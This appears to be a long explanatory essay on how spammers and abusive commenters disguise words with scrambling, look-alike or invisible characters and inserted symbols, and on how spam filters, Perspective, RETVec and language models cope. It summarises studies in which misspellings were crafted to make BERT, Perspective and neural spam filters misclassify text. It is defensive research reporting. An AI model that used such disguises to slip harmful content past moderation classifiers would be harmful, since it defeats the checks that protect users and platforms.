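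The formula can handle a "<" in place of a "c" the first time it occurs, because the two look similar. A table of how often each character had replaced each letter would have been simpler, but 160 lines are far too few to contain every substitution, and spammers could have beaten the table by choosing a new character.

To repair a text o, the program searches for the path x that maximizes P(x) × P(o | x). The first factor is larger for common words, and the second is larger for words that resemble the text. Based on its characters alone, "mortg3ge" could stand for "mortgage", "mortgege" or "mortgige", but the program chooses "mortgage" because the other two are not in the dictionary.

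Lee and Ng tested it on their sample of 849 disguised words from real spam:

| Disguise | Words | Restored correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted characters | 425 | 96.0% |
| Added or removed spaces | 68 | 95.6% |
| Misspelling | 293 | 91.5% |
| Substitution | 176 | 90.9% |
| All disguised words | 849 | 93.8% |

This is better evidence than WordAdjust's 56.3%, because spammers made these disguises. Most of the accuracy came from simple information. The program restored 86.7% of the words when it checked only whether two characters were the same, and 93.1% when it also had a rough description of the junk characters spammers insert. Measuring how characters look and sound, and treating spaces separately, added only 0.7 percentage points.

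The program also damaged ordinary text. By subtraction, it got about 210 of the 3,956 undisguised words wrong, or 5%. "Panasonic" became "pan sonic" and "dieting" became "editing", because the dictionary lacked the originals. A second version allowed for words outside the dictionary. It got more words right overall (95.6% instead of 94.5%) but restored fewer of the disguised ones (92.0%). Lee and Ng thought the first version was good enough for spam filtering, since they had never seen it turn an innocent word missing from the dictionary into a spam word.

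The tests did not include scrambling, and the model has no step for swapping two letters. It has to treat "mrotggae" as "mortgage" with letters replaced, added and missing, and each of these changes makes the path less probable. The model could probably repair a swap of two neighbouring letters, but it would often fail on a thorough scramble that sorting the letters would undo at once.

Speed was the main obstacle. The program has to follow many possible paths at once, and a carefully optimised version processed about 10 characters a second. Dropping the least promising paths raised the speed to 240. At that rate, a message of 2,400 characters takes ten seconds, and a provider receiving a million such messages a day would need about 116 copies of the program running continuously.

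Lee, Jeong and Choi, in *Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation*, later addressed this problem by merging states that produce characters with the same probabilities. They report far fewer states and similarly high accuracy.

### Cheaper comparisons

Mail filters mostly relied on faster and cruder methods. One was the regular expression, a pattern that matches many strings. SpamAssassin's *The ReplaceTags Plugin* describes an easier way to write these patterns. The administrator lists the look-alikes for each letter once, and every rule can refer to that list by name. Adding a new substitute for "a" updates every rule that uses the list. The SpamAssassin (2025) manual still documents this method.

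Loose patterns still need regular correction. SpamAssassin's rule for disguised versions of "valium" has to make exceptions for "verifiquem", a Portuguese verb form, and for "Volturno", an Italian river.

Filters can also convert look-alikes to ordinary letters and then apply their existing rules. Liu and Stamm (2007), in *Fighting unicode-obfuscated spam*, built a prototype that did this for SpamAssassin, and WordAdjust's character repair follows their design. Conversion works well for a Cyrillic letter with the same shape as a Latin one, but other characters are ambiguous. SpamAssassin's example lists include "1" under both "i" and "l", so a converter has to guess which letter the writer meant or treat "i", "l" and "1" as the same letter. Merging them has the same drawback as sorting, because it makes different words such as "fail" and "fall" identical.

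A third method, edit distance, counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one word into another. It is fast and copes well with "morgage", which is one edit from "mortgage", but it is a poor guide to scrambling. Sharma and Lewis compare "mortgage" with the scrambled "mrogtgae" and with the unrelated word "mortal". By the standard count, both are three edits away. (Their slides give larger figures, 6 for the scrambled word and 4 for "mortal", which would make the scrambled word look even less like "mortgage".)

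Sharma and Lewis wanted a measure that ignores the order of the letters. They divide the number of letters that two words have in common by the number in the two words combined, counting shared letters once:

similarity = c / (a + b − c)

Here a and b are the lengths of the two words and c is the number of shared letters. "Mrogtgae" and "mortgage" share all eight, so their similarity is 8/(8 + 8 − 8) = 1. "Mortal" shares five letters with "mortgage", which gives 5/(8 + 6 − 5), or about 0.56. "Viagra" and "mrogtgae" share three, which gives 0.27.

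This measure works on words that are both scrambled and missing letters, which WordAdjust's separate repairs could not handle. But it also gives "caliper" and "replica" a similarity of 1, so Sharma and Lewis used it as one clue among several and not to rewrite words.

### Counting the trick as evidence

A spam filter can use a disguise as evidence without identifying the word behind it. POPFile, a free machine-learning filter, does this by adding invented tokens, which its developers call pseudowords, to the words it counts for a message. It adds "trick:dottedwords" when it finds dots inside a word, as in "Mort.gage". Another pseudoword records words with a space or other character between the letters, and a third records text in the same colour as the background.

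The filter learns how strongly these tokens indicate spam just as it does for the word "mortgage". One token covers every word disguised by the same method. After a few dozen spam messages with dotted words, "trick:dottedwords" counts against the next message that uses them, even if the filter has never processed that spelling. Spammers can produce unlimited spellings, but they have far fewer methods of doing so. In *SPUTR*, Graham-Cumming (2006) had collected 55 distinct tricks in just over three years, many of them unrelated to spelling.

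POPFile performed poorly against spam at first. In *Pseudo-words for spam detection in an unmodified Naive Bayesian Text Classifier*, Graham-Cumming credits the pseudowords and better email-parsing code with raising its accuracy to over 99.8%. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from recognising disguised words, because the pseudowords also recorded headers, images, colours and much else.

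POPFile's list has no pseudoword for scrambling. Scrambling is easier to undo than inserted characters, but harder to recognise as a deliberate trick. A dot in the middle of a word is easy to spot and rarely has an innocent explanation, while a scrambled word contains only ordinary letters and looks much like a typing error.

Hand-written rules can penalise disguises too. An example rule in SpamAssassin's documentation gives 1.5 points for "Viagra" in plain spelling and 3 points for a disguised version. SpamAssassin's list of tests includes rules for drug names with gaps between the letters and for several drug names run together into one word. The rule for names run together was worth 3.3 points when SpamAssassin ran without its learned filter and online checks, but only 0.235 when it used both, presumably because it then had enough other evidence to catch most of the same messages.

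Lee and Ng doubted that a filter could detect disguises reliably without decoding them. They trained a simple classifier on 100 lines of text, using the number of symbols inside words, the average word length, the number of words missing from the dictionary and the number of tokens. It correctly sorted 70% of new lines into disguised and ordinary. They reported 8% false positives and 22% false negatives, which are probably shares of all lines because they add up to the 30% it got wrong. Half the lines were ordinary, so the classifier would have caught 56% of the disguised lines and wrongly flagged 16% of the ordinary ones.

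A version based on two hidden Markov models, one for disguised text and one for ordinary text, reached 84%. Lee and Ng blamed the remaining errors on the typos, odd web addresses, emoticons and unfamiliar names common in ordinary email.

Sharma and Lewis got much better results a year later by looking for disguised versions of particular words. They listed 727 words that spammers often hid, and collected 67,907 disguised words and 250,000 ordinary ones. Their detector used each word's length, the symbols and digits inside it, its similarity to the closest word on the list, and whether it was in a dictionary. The dictionary check should help with words like "caliper". The best version classified about 97% of words correctly. It had far more training data than Lee and Ng's classifier, and it could distinguish a strange word that resembled "mortgage" from one that resembled nothing on the list.

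The detector marked words as very likely or fairly likely to be disguised, and Proofpoint's main filter learned how much weight to give each signal when classifying a message. In a test on 400,000 spam messages and 112,000 legitimate ones, this halved missed spam with almost no increase in false positives. Overall accuracy rose by about 0.3 percentage points, which implies that the filter missed only about 0.8% of spam without the detector and about 0.4% with it. Disguised words were therefore responsible for a good part of the spam that had been getting through.

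Graham-Cumming found that the share of spam containing no tricks rose between July 2003 and April 2004. Spammers may have noticed that tricks could make their messages easier to filter, but his figures do not show whether this caused the rise.

### The same trick in 2026

Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign of phishing (fraudulent email that tries to obtain money or passwords) in which senders put invisible characters inside words such as "funding". Recipients saw the ordinary word, but a filter searching for "funding" would have missed it unless it removed the invisible characters first. On 8 February 2026, Microsoft's test for such characters matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million, and the senders kept using the trick heavily for about three months.

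Microsoft advises filter operators to remove these characters before searching for words and to treat their presence as a strong sign of abuse. A filter that removes the characters without first recording them loses the evidence that someone tried to hide a word.

Even this signal produced false positives at first. Microsoft's test matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same invisible characters, until the researchers made an exception for them. Sublime Security's *Body* (2026), a detection rule from June, looks for clusters of invisible characters in messages that also mention student loans. Requiring both should reduce false positives.

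The invisible characters seem to have done little to get messages past Microsoft's own filter. Over 99% of the messages triggered defences that did not depend on spotting them, such as checks on the sender and the links. The senders eventually stopped using the characters but kept sending messages.

Microsoft's filter can also take a picture of a message and read the text from the picture. This handles invisible characters and most look-alikes in one step, because the filter reads what the recipient sees. It doesn't help with scrambled words, which are still scrambled in the picture.

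### What the record predicts

The history of spam supports four predictions about other systems that classify text, with different degrees of confidence:

1. **A classifier that relies on exact words will miss disguised ones.** This is the best supported of the four. It held for the keyword filters of 2003, and Microsoft was still warning about the same weakness in 2026.

2. **A disguise that senders reuse will become evidence against them.** This depends on the classifier continuing to learn from recent messages, as Graham's did, or on its developers adding a signal for the trick. A classifier that its developers train once and then leave unchanged would not improve in this way.

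3. **Combined disguises will defeat a repair designed for only one of them.** Sørensen and Larsen measured this for look-alike characters with scrambling, and reported it as a known limit for scrambling with misspelling. Combinations are also harder for the recipient to read, so a sender can't keep adding disguises indefinitely.

4. **Accurate repair of many kinds of disguise will take a lot of computing time.** The main evidence is Lee and Ng's program, which ran on the computers of 2005, so the exact speeds no longer matter much. Scrambling on its own is an exception, because sorting the letters reverses it almost for free.

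## Did neural classifiers inherit the weakness?

Neural classifiers did inherit the weakness, and some early ones seem to have been easier to mislead with a misspelling than Graham's filter. A neural network is a program that learns from labelled examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers. It can learn how words work together in a sentence, which a filter that counts words one at a time can't. But many of these networks start by looking up each word in a fixed list, and they get no information from a spelling that isn't on it.

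Some developers responded by putting a repair step in front of the classifier, as WordAdjust had done for SpamAssassin. Others rebuilt the classifier to read characters instead of words.

### Perspective in 2017

Perspective, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores how toxic a comment is. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. Jigsaw and Google built the service from millions of comments rated by panels of ten people.

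For *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine rude phrases from Perspective's demonstration page on 24 February 2017 and made small changes to the insulting words. Some changes put a dot or spaces between letters, and others doubled a letter. The original phrases scored between 79% and 91% for toxicity, and the altered ones scored between 2% and 20%. Swapping two inner letters of "stupid", the smallest possible scrambling, lowered one phrase's score from 89% to 17%.

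Hosseini and colleagues kept trying changes until one worked, so their nine phrases show that Perspective could fail, but not how often it did. They found the service somewhat robust to random changes. It scored most misspelled or random words at 34%, close to the .4 that Graham gave to words new to his filter.

Graham's filter could use the rest of the email when a word was scrambled, but a rude comment may be one sentence long, and a single word may be what makes it toxic. If the classifier can't recognise that word, it has almost no other evidence to use.

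Perspective's false positives suggest the same dependence on single words. When Hosseini and colleagues added "not" to "It's stupid and wrong", its toxicity score fell only from 89% to 83%.

They also suggested three defences. Jigsaw could train the model on misspelled insults, though they thought it impractical to cover every variant. Jigsaw could also run a spelling checker first, at the risk of more false alarms. A website could block users for a while after several failed attempts, which would make it harder to find a spelling that worked.

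### Repairing the text first

Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018) tested the repair approach on a larger scale in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*. They took 24 toxic comments from the Perspective site and used a program to create 1,000 versions of each, disguising the insulting words with look-alike characters, inserted punctuation and repeated letters. They did this once with moderate disguises and once with heavy ones.

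By then Jigsaw had updated the model, and nearly all the original comments scored close to 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1. With moderate disguises, 18 of the 24 comments averaged below 0.5, and with heavy ones, 22 did. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano then ran a normalisation program on each comment before sending it to Perspective. This brought the average score back to within 0.03 of the original for 21 comments in the moderate test and 20 in the heavy one. The largest remaining gaps were 0.15 and 0.26.

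These results probably overstate how well the program works. It looks for disguised versions of words on a list, and Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano made the list by picking out the toxic words in the same 24 comments they tested it on. WordAdjust's test had the same flaw. All 24 comments were toxic, so the test doesn't show how often the program would turn a harmless word into an insult. The program also roughly doubled the processing time. They left swapped letters for future work.

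In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) tested swapped letters, and their repair step did not need a list of forbidden words. BERT first classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90.3% accuracy. A program then tried changes to one inner letter of one word until BERT gave the wrong answer or there were no changes left to try. Accuracy fell to 45.8%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

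That figure describes a worst case. BERT got credit for a review only if it classified the review correctly whichever change was made, so a single random typo would do much less damage. The result is still striking because a person reading the review would hardly notice the change.

Pruthi and colleagues compared two defences, adversarial training and a separate network that guesses the intended words and passes them to BERT. In adversarial training, developers generate misspellings that fool a model and then train the model on them. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, also describes a variant that builds the misspellings into the training objective instead of adding examples.

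| One-letter change | Accuracy after adversarial training | Accuracy with word recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Two neighbours swapped | 69.2% | 88.3% |
| A letter dropped | 63.6% | 81.1% |
| A letter added | 50.0% | 78.0% |

Without any defence, swaps alone reduced accuracy to 64.1%, so adversarial training recovered only about five points. Word recognition recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. When the program could choose among all types of change, word recognition raised accuracy from 45.8% to 75%.

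The recogniser does so well on swaps because it records a word's first letter, its last letter and how many times each letter occurs in between, but not the order of those inner letters. "Mortgage" and "mrotggae" therefore have the same representation. This is the same idea as sorting the inner letters, except that the recogniser also uses the rest of the sentence to choose between words such as "form" and "from". The two points still missing after a swap are probably due to its ordinary mistakes, such as failing on rare words.

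Pruthi and colleagues measured those mistakes by misspelling nearly every word of four letters or more, using a mix of error types. The recogniser got 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 11.2% for After The Deadline, the best free spelling checker they could find.

### Why reading letters can make things worse

A classifier that reads letters, or pieces of words, might be expected to cope better with misspellings than one that looks up whole words. Pruthi and colleagues found the opposite. Their explanation is that such a classifier gives an attacker more options, and they measure this with a quantity they call sensitivity:

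sensitivity = different inputs that reach the classifier / misspellings tried

The full definition averages sensitivity over many sentences, but a single word can illustrate it. Swapping neighbouring inner letters of "mortgage" gives five misspellings. A classifier with a list of whole words treats all five as "unknown", so its sensitivity is 1/5. If it can classify the sentence correctly without that word, none of the five swaps will fool it. A classifier that reads letters receives five different inputs, so its sensitivity is 5/5, and the attacker needs only one of them to produce a wrong answer.

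A good repair step should therefore make few mistakes and make the same mistake each time. Pruthi and colleagues found that these aims often conflict, and that a recogniser with fewer errors did not always protect the classifier better.

### Neural spam filters

Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, trained six neural spam filters and tested them on altered mail. Five of the filters used lists of whole words. The sixth, a smaller version of BERT called DistilBERT, splits unfamiliar words into pieces.

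This table gives their accuracy on the Enron collection, which contains about 17,000 spam messages and about as many legitimate ones. In these tests, Hotoğlu and colleagues altered the words that most affected a message's score.

| Filter | Unaltered | Letters swapped | Letters inserted | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6% | 85.1% | 64.4% | 65.4% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1% | 89.8% | 79.9% | 80.5% |
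| Dense network | 98.4% | 89.8% | 79.4% | 79.6% |
| Convolutional network | 98.9% | 88.4% | 77.1% | 77.6% |
| Transformer | 97.2% | 90.1% | 85.4% | 85.7% |
| DistilBERT | 97.3% | 72.7% | 63.7% | 81.3% |

About half the messages were spam, and almost all the new errors were spam that got through. An accuracy of 64% therefore means roughly seven in ten spam messages got through.

For the five whole-word filters, inserting letters into a word had almost the same effect as deleting the whole word. The two columns never differ by more than a point, as would be expected if the filters ignore misspelled words. Swapping letters did less damage, possibly because some swaps left a word unchanged or produced a misspelling already on the filter's list.

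DistilBERT did much worse with misspelled words than with missing ones. Its accuracy was 81.3% when the words were deleted, 72.7% when their letters were swapped, and 63.7% when letters were inserted. The pieces of a misspelled word probably gave it false evidence, which would fit Pruthi and colleagues' finding about classifiers that use pieces of words.

The results depended heavily on which words were scrambled. When Hotoğlu and colleagues picked the words by a different method, swapping letters reduced the LSTM's accuracy only to 97.1% and DistilBERT's to 90.4%. A spammer who doesn't know which words a filter relies on would presumably get results closer to these.

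The test's design also made the filters look weaker than a working spam filter would be. Hotoğlu and colleagues removed numbers, punctuation and links before classification, although links and digits had helped older filters catch misspelled spam. They also did not retrain the filters on the altered messages, so the filters could not learn to treat the misspellings as evidence of spam. They cite an earlier study in which obfuscation had only a limited effect on two older kinds of learned filter, while adding or replacing words did serious damage.

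Changing whole words or sentences gave mixed results. Replacing words with synonyms lowered no filter's accuracy by more than about 3.5 points. Adding a legitimate sentence to spam left five of the six filters with at least 91% accuracy, but the convolutional network fell to 59%. Adding a spam sentence to legitimate mail reduced the transformer's accuracy to 56%, mostly through false positives.

The filters did worst on messages written entirely by AI. Graham had remarked in 2003 that rewriting a sales pitch in ordinary language would take AI. Hotoğlu and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, write 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails. DistilBERT classified 71% of them correctly. The other five filters classified between 32% and 46% correctly, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The filters were trained on much older mail, so unfamiliar topics and styles may explain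 part of the result.

### Perspective's second design

Jigsaw rebuilt Perspective around a model that reads characters. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) explains that a fixed vocabulary makes a classifier vulnerable to misspellings, emojis and disguised words. The new model has no vocabulary. It reads text as bytes, the numbers computers use to store characters, and learns how to group them.

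At each position the model considers groups of one to four bytes. If a text begins with "mortgage", the candidates at the letter "t" are "t", "rt", "tga" and "mort". The model scores the candidates and combines them, giving more weight to those with higher scores. It then merges neighbouring positions, which halves the length of the text and offsets some of the extra work of reading single characters. The zero in "m0rtgage" changes "mort" but leaves "tga" and "gage" intact, whereas a whole-word list would fail to recognise any of the word.

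Lees and colleagues tested the model on English comments in which a program had replaced between 0% and 50% of the letters. The replacements included digits and symbols, and the program deleted some vowels. It disguised harmless comments as well as toxic ones, so a classifier could not do well by treating odd spelling as a sign of toxicity. This makes the test harder than spam filtering, where disguised spelling is itself evidence of spam.

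The score is how often a model ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. With no letters replaced, all the models scored around 86. None had been trained specifically on disguised text, and all got worse as the share of replaced letters rose. The character model scored higher than the other three, including the old Perspective, at every level from 10% to 50%.

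Lees and colleagues then trained two of the models on comments with 30% of the letters replaced. The character model recovered completely, scoring 86.0. The mT5-small model, which reads pieces of words, recovered most of its loss and scored 84.5, about two points below its score on ordinary text. Reading characters therefore added another point and a half. The test did not include scrambling.

Reading characters made the new model slightly worse on ordinary English. On comments from Perspective's traffic, its larger version scored 97.7, while a BERT model with a custom vocabulary scored 98.2. Jigsaw introduced the new model for ten languages in December 2021 but kept English on the older system at first.

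Perspective still often missed subtle toxicity. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, wrote 250 correctly spelled sentences, most of them subtly insulting or manipulative. Perspective recognised only 5% of the toxic ones, while GPT-3, a general language model, recognised 52% after being shown a few examples. The comparison was unfair to Perspective, because Piedras and colleagues wrote most of the sentences to fool it. They believed the service was running the new model, but the delay for English makes this uncertain. Perspective also rated all 18 harmless sentences with swear words as toxic, so it still depended heavily on particular words.

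Perspective will close after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a separate tool of this kind. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a discussion among users of the forum software Discourse, one user asks whether to switch to general language models, and another says yes.

### RETVec in Gmail

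Google took a different approach to characters in its spam filter. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a component that converts each word into a list of 256 numbers, which a classifier uses in place of a vocabulary.

In the conversion, an encoder first writes each of the word's first 16 characters as a 24-digit binary number, so every Unicode character has its own code and no word is "unknown". A small network then compresses those 384 digits into the 256 numbers. Google trained this network on words from 157 languages, mostly with letters missing, added, replaced or swapped. The network learned to give similar numbers to versions of the same word, such as "mortgage" and "morgtage", and dissimilar numbers to different words.

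Google announced in November 2023 that switching to RETVec had improved Gmail's spam detection by 38%, reduced false positives by 19.4%, and cut the model's use of Google's AI chips by 83%. Lee and Ng's 2005 program had been too slow for a busy mail server, whereas Gmail's filter became better at reading disguised words while using much less computation.

The 38% is probably a share of the spam the old model missed, since a filter that already catches nearly all spam can't catch 38% more. Bursztein and colleagues report what is probably the same improvement in more detail. At a false positive rate of 0.80%, the new model caught about 0.51 percentage points more spam, which was 38% of what the old one would have missed. The old model must therefore have missed about 1.3% of spam and the new one about 0.8%, so the new model would catch some 500 more of every 100,000 spam messages. Sharma and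 Lewis's detector had brought Proofpoint a similar gain in 2006.

Because both models in this comparison had the same false positive rate, the 19.4% reduction must come from a separate measurement. Google doesn't say how much of the improvement came from misspelled words. Its list of spammers' tricks includes look-alike characters, invisible characters and keyword stuffing, but not scrambling.

### Architecture or training data?

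Bursztein and colleagues also tested RETVec's encoder without the trained network, which helps separate the effect of the design from that of training on misspelled words. They trained the same small BERT model to sort news stories by topic, changing only how words were encoded. They then used three attack programs to alter characters in the stories and cause each version of the model to misclassify them.

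| How the model receives words | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Pieces of words (SentencePiece) | 71.3% |
| Pieces of words (BPE) | 67.8% |
| Whole words | 63.9% |
| RETVec's encoder alone | 45.6% |
| RETVec's encoder with the trained network | 44.8% |

Almost all the improvement came from the encoder, and the trained network added less than a point. As Pruthi and colleagues had found, models that read whole words did better than models that read pieces of words, but here a model that read characters did better than both. Reading characters is therefore not a weakness in itself. Even with RETVec, the attacks reduced the model's accuracy from 93.7% to 51.7%.

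With random typing errors, by contrast, the trained network improved RETVec's resilience by up to 15% as the share of misspelled words rose, and it removed much of the damage from swapped letters. The encoder records the position of each letter, so a swap changes its output, and a later part of the model has to learn that both spellings are the same word. Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser doesn't need this training for swapped inner letters because it ignores their order.

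Training a classifier on misspelled text seems to work well when later misspellings resemble those in the training data. It restored nearly all of mT5-small's accuracy in Lees and colleagues' test, where a program replaced letters at random. But it did little for BERT when an attacker could try one change after another and keep whichever worked. A design that turned many spellings into the same input gave better protection against that kind of attacker.

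The size of the classifier matters too. When Bursztein and colleagues used RETVec with a larger BERT model pretrained on English web pages, the trained network made a significant difference only once more than half the words contained errors. The larger model had presumably learned to handle moderate misspelling without it.

RETVec is free to use, but it was not ready for chatbots when Google released it. A language model writes by choosing each token from a numbered list, and RETVec's 256 numbers don't correspond to entries on that list. Bursztein and colleagues tried several workarounds, without clear success.

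## Can language models read scrambled text?

The strongest language models read scrambled text very well. In 2023, GPT-4 correctly answered 97.7% of a set of news questions from ordinary passages, and 95.7% after researchers scrambled the inner letters of every word longer than three letters. Smaller models lose much more accuracy, and the loss can vary widely between models of about the same size.

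The result is surprising because most language models don't receive individual letters. RETVec encodes a word character by character, but a chatbot's model receives pieces of words from a fixed list, and scrambling a word changes almost all of its pieces.

### How a word becomes tokens

A tokeniser is the program that cuts text into tokens before a language model processes it. One common method is byte-pair encoding, the "BPE" in the RETVec comparison. It starts with a large collection of text split into single characters, joins the two neighbouring tokens that occur together most often into a new token, and repeats. After tens of thousands of joins, most common words are single tokens, while rarer words are several tokens. The finished list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives vocabulary sizes from about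 33,000 tokens for Mistral-7B to 256,000 for Gemma 2.

To split new text, the tokeniser goes back to single characters and repeats its joins in the order it learned them. Every tokeniser has its own list, but suppose one has learned the seven joins below:

| Join | "mortgage" becomes |
|---|---|
| (start) | m · o · r · t · g · a · g · e |
| o + r | m · or · t · g · a · g · e |
| m + or | mor · t · g · a · g · e |
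| a + g | mor · t · g · ag · e |
| ag + e | mor · t · g · age |
| mor + t | mort · g · age |
| g + age | mort · gage |
| mort + gage | mortgage |

None of these joins applies to "mrotggae". The "o" comes after the "r" instead of before it, and the "a" is followed by an "e" instead of a "g", so all eight letters stay separate. A real tokeniser has many other joins, such as r + o, and would probably produce a few short pieces.

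BERT uses a related method called WordPiece, which puts "##" before any piece that continues a word. Sperduti and Moreo trained a WordPiece tokeniser on ordinary Wikipedia text. It keeps "people" and "because" as single tokens, but splits "complain" into "compl" and "##ain", and "remember" into "rem" and "##ember".

The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token in a table. The table doesn't record how the token is spelled. Sperduti and Moreo point out that if "person" is one token, the scrambled "peorsn" reaches the model as something completely different, and the model can't compare the letters of the two as a human reader would. It can recognize the scrambled word only if it has learned from its training text that certain odd sequences of tokens mean the same as a familiar word.

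### Familiar pieces instead of an unknown word

Graham's filter and the neural classifiers with whole-word lists would have treated "mrotggae" as an unknown word, with no way to connect it to "mortgage".

A language model can normally represent any spelling, because its vocabulary includes single characters or bytes. It has also processed the short pieces that make up a scrambled word many times as parts of other words, and the rest of the sentence provides context. Its training text probably included many typing errors, along with enough correct text to show what the writers meant.

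The pieces can also mislead a model, as they probably did with DistilBERT in the spam tests. But DistilBERT is small and was trained on far less text than modern chatbot models, so its results may be weak evidence about larger models.

### GPT-4 on scrambled news

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, tested how well models could use a scrambled passage. They collected 346 multiple-choice questions about news from March to August 2023, which was too recent for the models to have memorised. Each question came with a short passage containing the answer. The researchers scrambled the passage but not the question or the choices.

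| Model | Ordinary passage | Inner letters scrambled | All letters scrambled | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.7% | 95.7% | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97.1% | 93.1% | 81.8% | 52.6% |
| Llama-2-70b | 88.4% | 80.6% | 67.9% | 57.2% |
| Llama-2-13b | 66.2% | 57.8% | 47.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama-2-7b | 47.4% | 43.6% | 38.7% | 39.3% |

The numbers in the Llama names give each model's size in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

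In the last column, random letters replaced the words, so the passage was useless. GPT-4 still got 62.1% right by guessing or from general knowledge. A fair measure of reading has to subtract this:

share of the passage's benefit kept = (scrambled − random) / (ordinary − random)

With inner letters scrambled, GPT-4 kept (95.7 − 62.1)/(97.7 − 62.1), or about 94%, of the benefit it got from the ordinary passage. With all letters scrambled, including the first and last, it kept 88%. Llama-2-70b kept 75% with inner letters scrambled and 34% with all letters scrambled. Llama-2-7b kept about half and none, respectively, though it gained only eight points from the ordinary passage.

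Cao and colleagues also asked the models to write out the original sentences, and measured how much this reduced the edit distance from the scrambled text to the original. GPT-4 reduced it by 97% when only the inner letters were scrambled and by 96% when all of them were. GPT-3.5 reduced it by 91% and 78%. Llama-2-70b reduced it by 71% when only the inner letters were scrambled, but when all of them were, its sentences were further from the originals than the scrambled text was.

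Scrambling reduced GPT-4's accuracy only slightly, even when the model had to reason about the text. On maths word problems with all letters scrambled but the digits intact, its accuracy fell from 66.9% to 64.2%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 52.8% to 29.9%.

Cao and colleagues could not explain GPT-4's ability to read scrambled text, because OpenAI had published little about how it built the model. They suggested that the model's size or errors in its training text might be responsible. To test the second idea, they trained Llama-2-13b further on Wikipedia text in which they had swapped neighbouring letters in some of the words. Llama became much better at restoring sentences with scrambled inner letters, and about as good as a copy trained on fully scrambled words. Swapped letters, an ordinary typing error, can therefore teach a model to read much heavier scrambling, although this doesn't prove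 that GPT-4 learned it that way.

### Spelling or context?

A model could work out a scrambled word from its letters or guess it from the rest of the sentence. In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by scrambling one long word in each of 7,556 passages. For example, "relationship" became "relatinioshp". They varied the share of the word's inner letters they scrambled and the share of the other words they replaced with underscores, each from none to all.

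They then looked inside three Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. A language model passes its tokens through a series of layers, and each layer produces new activations. Wei and colleagues compared the activations for the ordinary word (x) with those for the last piece of the scrambled word (y):

similarity = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity between the scrambled word and the original was around 0 at the first layer and rose through the layers. By the end, it was close to 1 with a quarter of the inner letters scrambled, but only about 0.5 with all of them scrambled.

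Blanking out all the other words lowered the similarity only slightly, so these models seem to have recovered the scrambled word mainly from its spelling.

Context may still help a language model read scrambled words. Wei and colleagues used only words of at least ten letters, which can rarely be confused with another word, whereas a reader needs context to tell a scrambled "form" from "from". Llama also processes text from left to right, so a measurement taken at the scrambled word can't include any help from the words after it. The model could still use those words when it writes an answer.

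The score also measures similarity inside the model, not whether the model answers correctly. Wei and colleagues did find that when a scrambled word scored lower, the model's predictions of what came next usually differed more from those it made after the ordinary word. But in the 70-billion-parameter model, similarity dropped in the later layers for heavily scrambled words, which did not happen in the smaller models. Wei and colleagues suggest that the larger model had begun to treat these words as unrelated to the originals. Larger models generally answer questions about scrambled text better, so the drop probably reflects a limit of the score more than a failure to read.

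### Training on scrambled text

Sperduti and Moreo trained small versions of BERT on scrambled text from the start. They had found that few English words become identical when the order of their inner letters is lost, so a model should be able to learn English without that order.

Researchers trained one model on ordinary Wikipedia text, a second on the same text with the inner letters of each word in alphabetical order, and a third with all the letters of each word in alphabetical order. After equal training, the three averaged 0.712, 0.675 and 0.694 on a standard set of eight language tests, where higher is better. With four times as much training, the second model rose to 0.709, while the third stayed at 0.694. The extra training may not have helped the third model because sorting all the letters gives about ten times as many words the same spelling as another word as sorting only the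 inner letters does.

The ordinary model did not get the extra training, so 0.709 does not show that the second model had caught up. The experiment also differs from reading spam because alphabetical sorting gives each word one fixed new spelling, so "because" was "bacesue" every time. The model in effect learned English with a different vocabulary and never had to recognise a word in an arrangement it hadn't processed before. The results support the view that scrambling leaves most of a text's information intact, but whether a model trained on ordinary text can use that information is a separate question.

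### One token per letter

A scrambled word often breaks into very short tokens, so a model needs to be able to put the word together from them. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*. They made every character its own token in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, but kept the letters in their normal order.

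| Model | Normal tokens | One token per character | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.9% | 86.4% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3% | 58.6% | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% | 34.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 69.6% | 13.2 |

The larger models performed almost as well without whole-word tokens, although their training data rarely contained text split this way. The smallest model lost more than half its accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B lost about twice as much as the Qwen model of the same size, so size is only part of the explanation.

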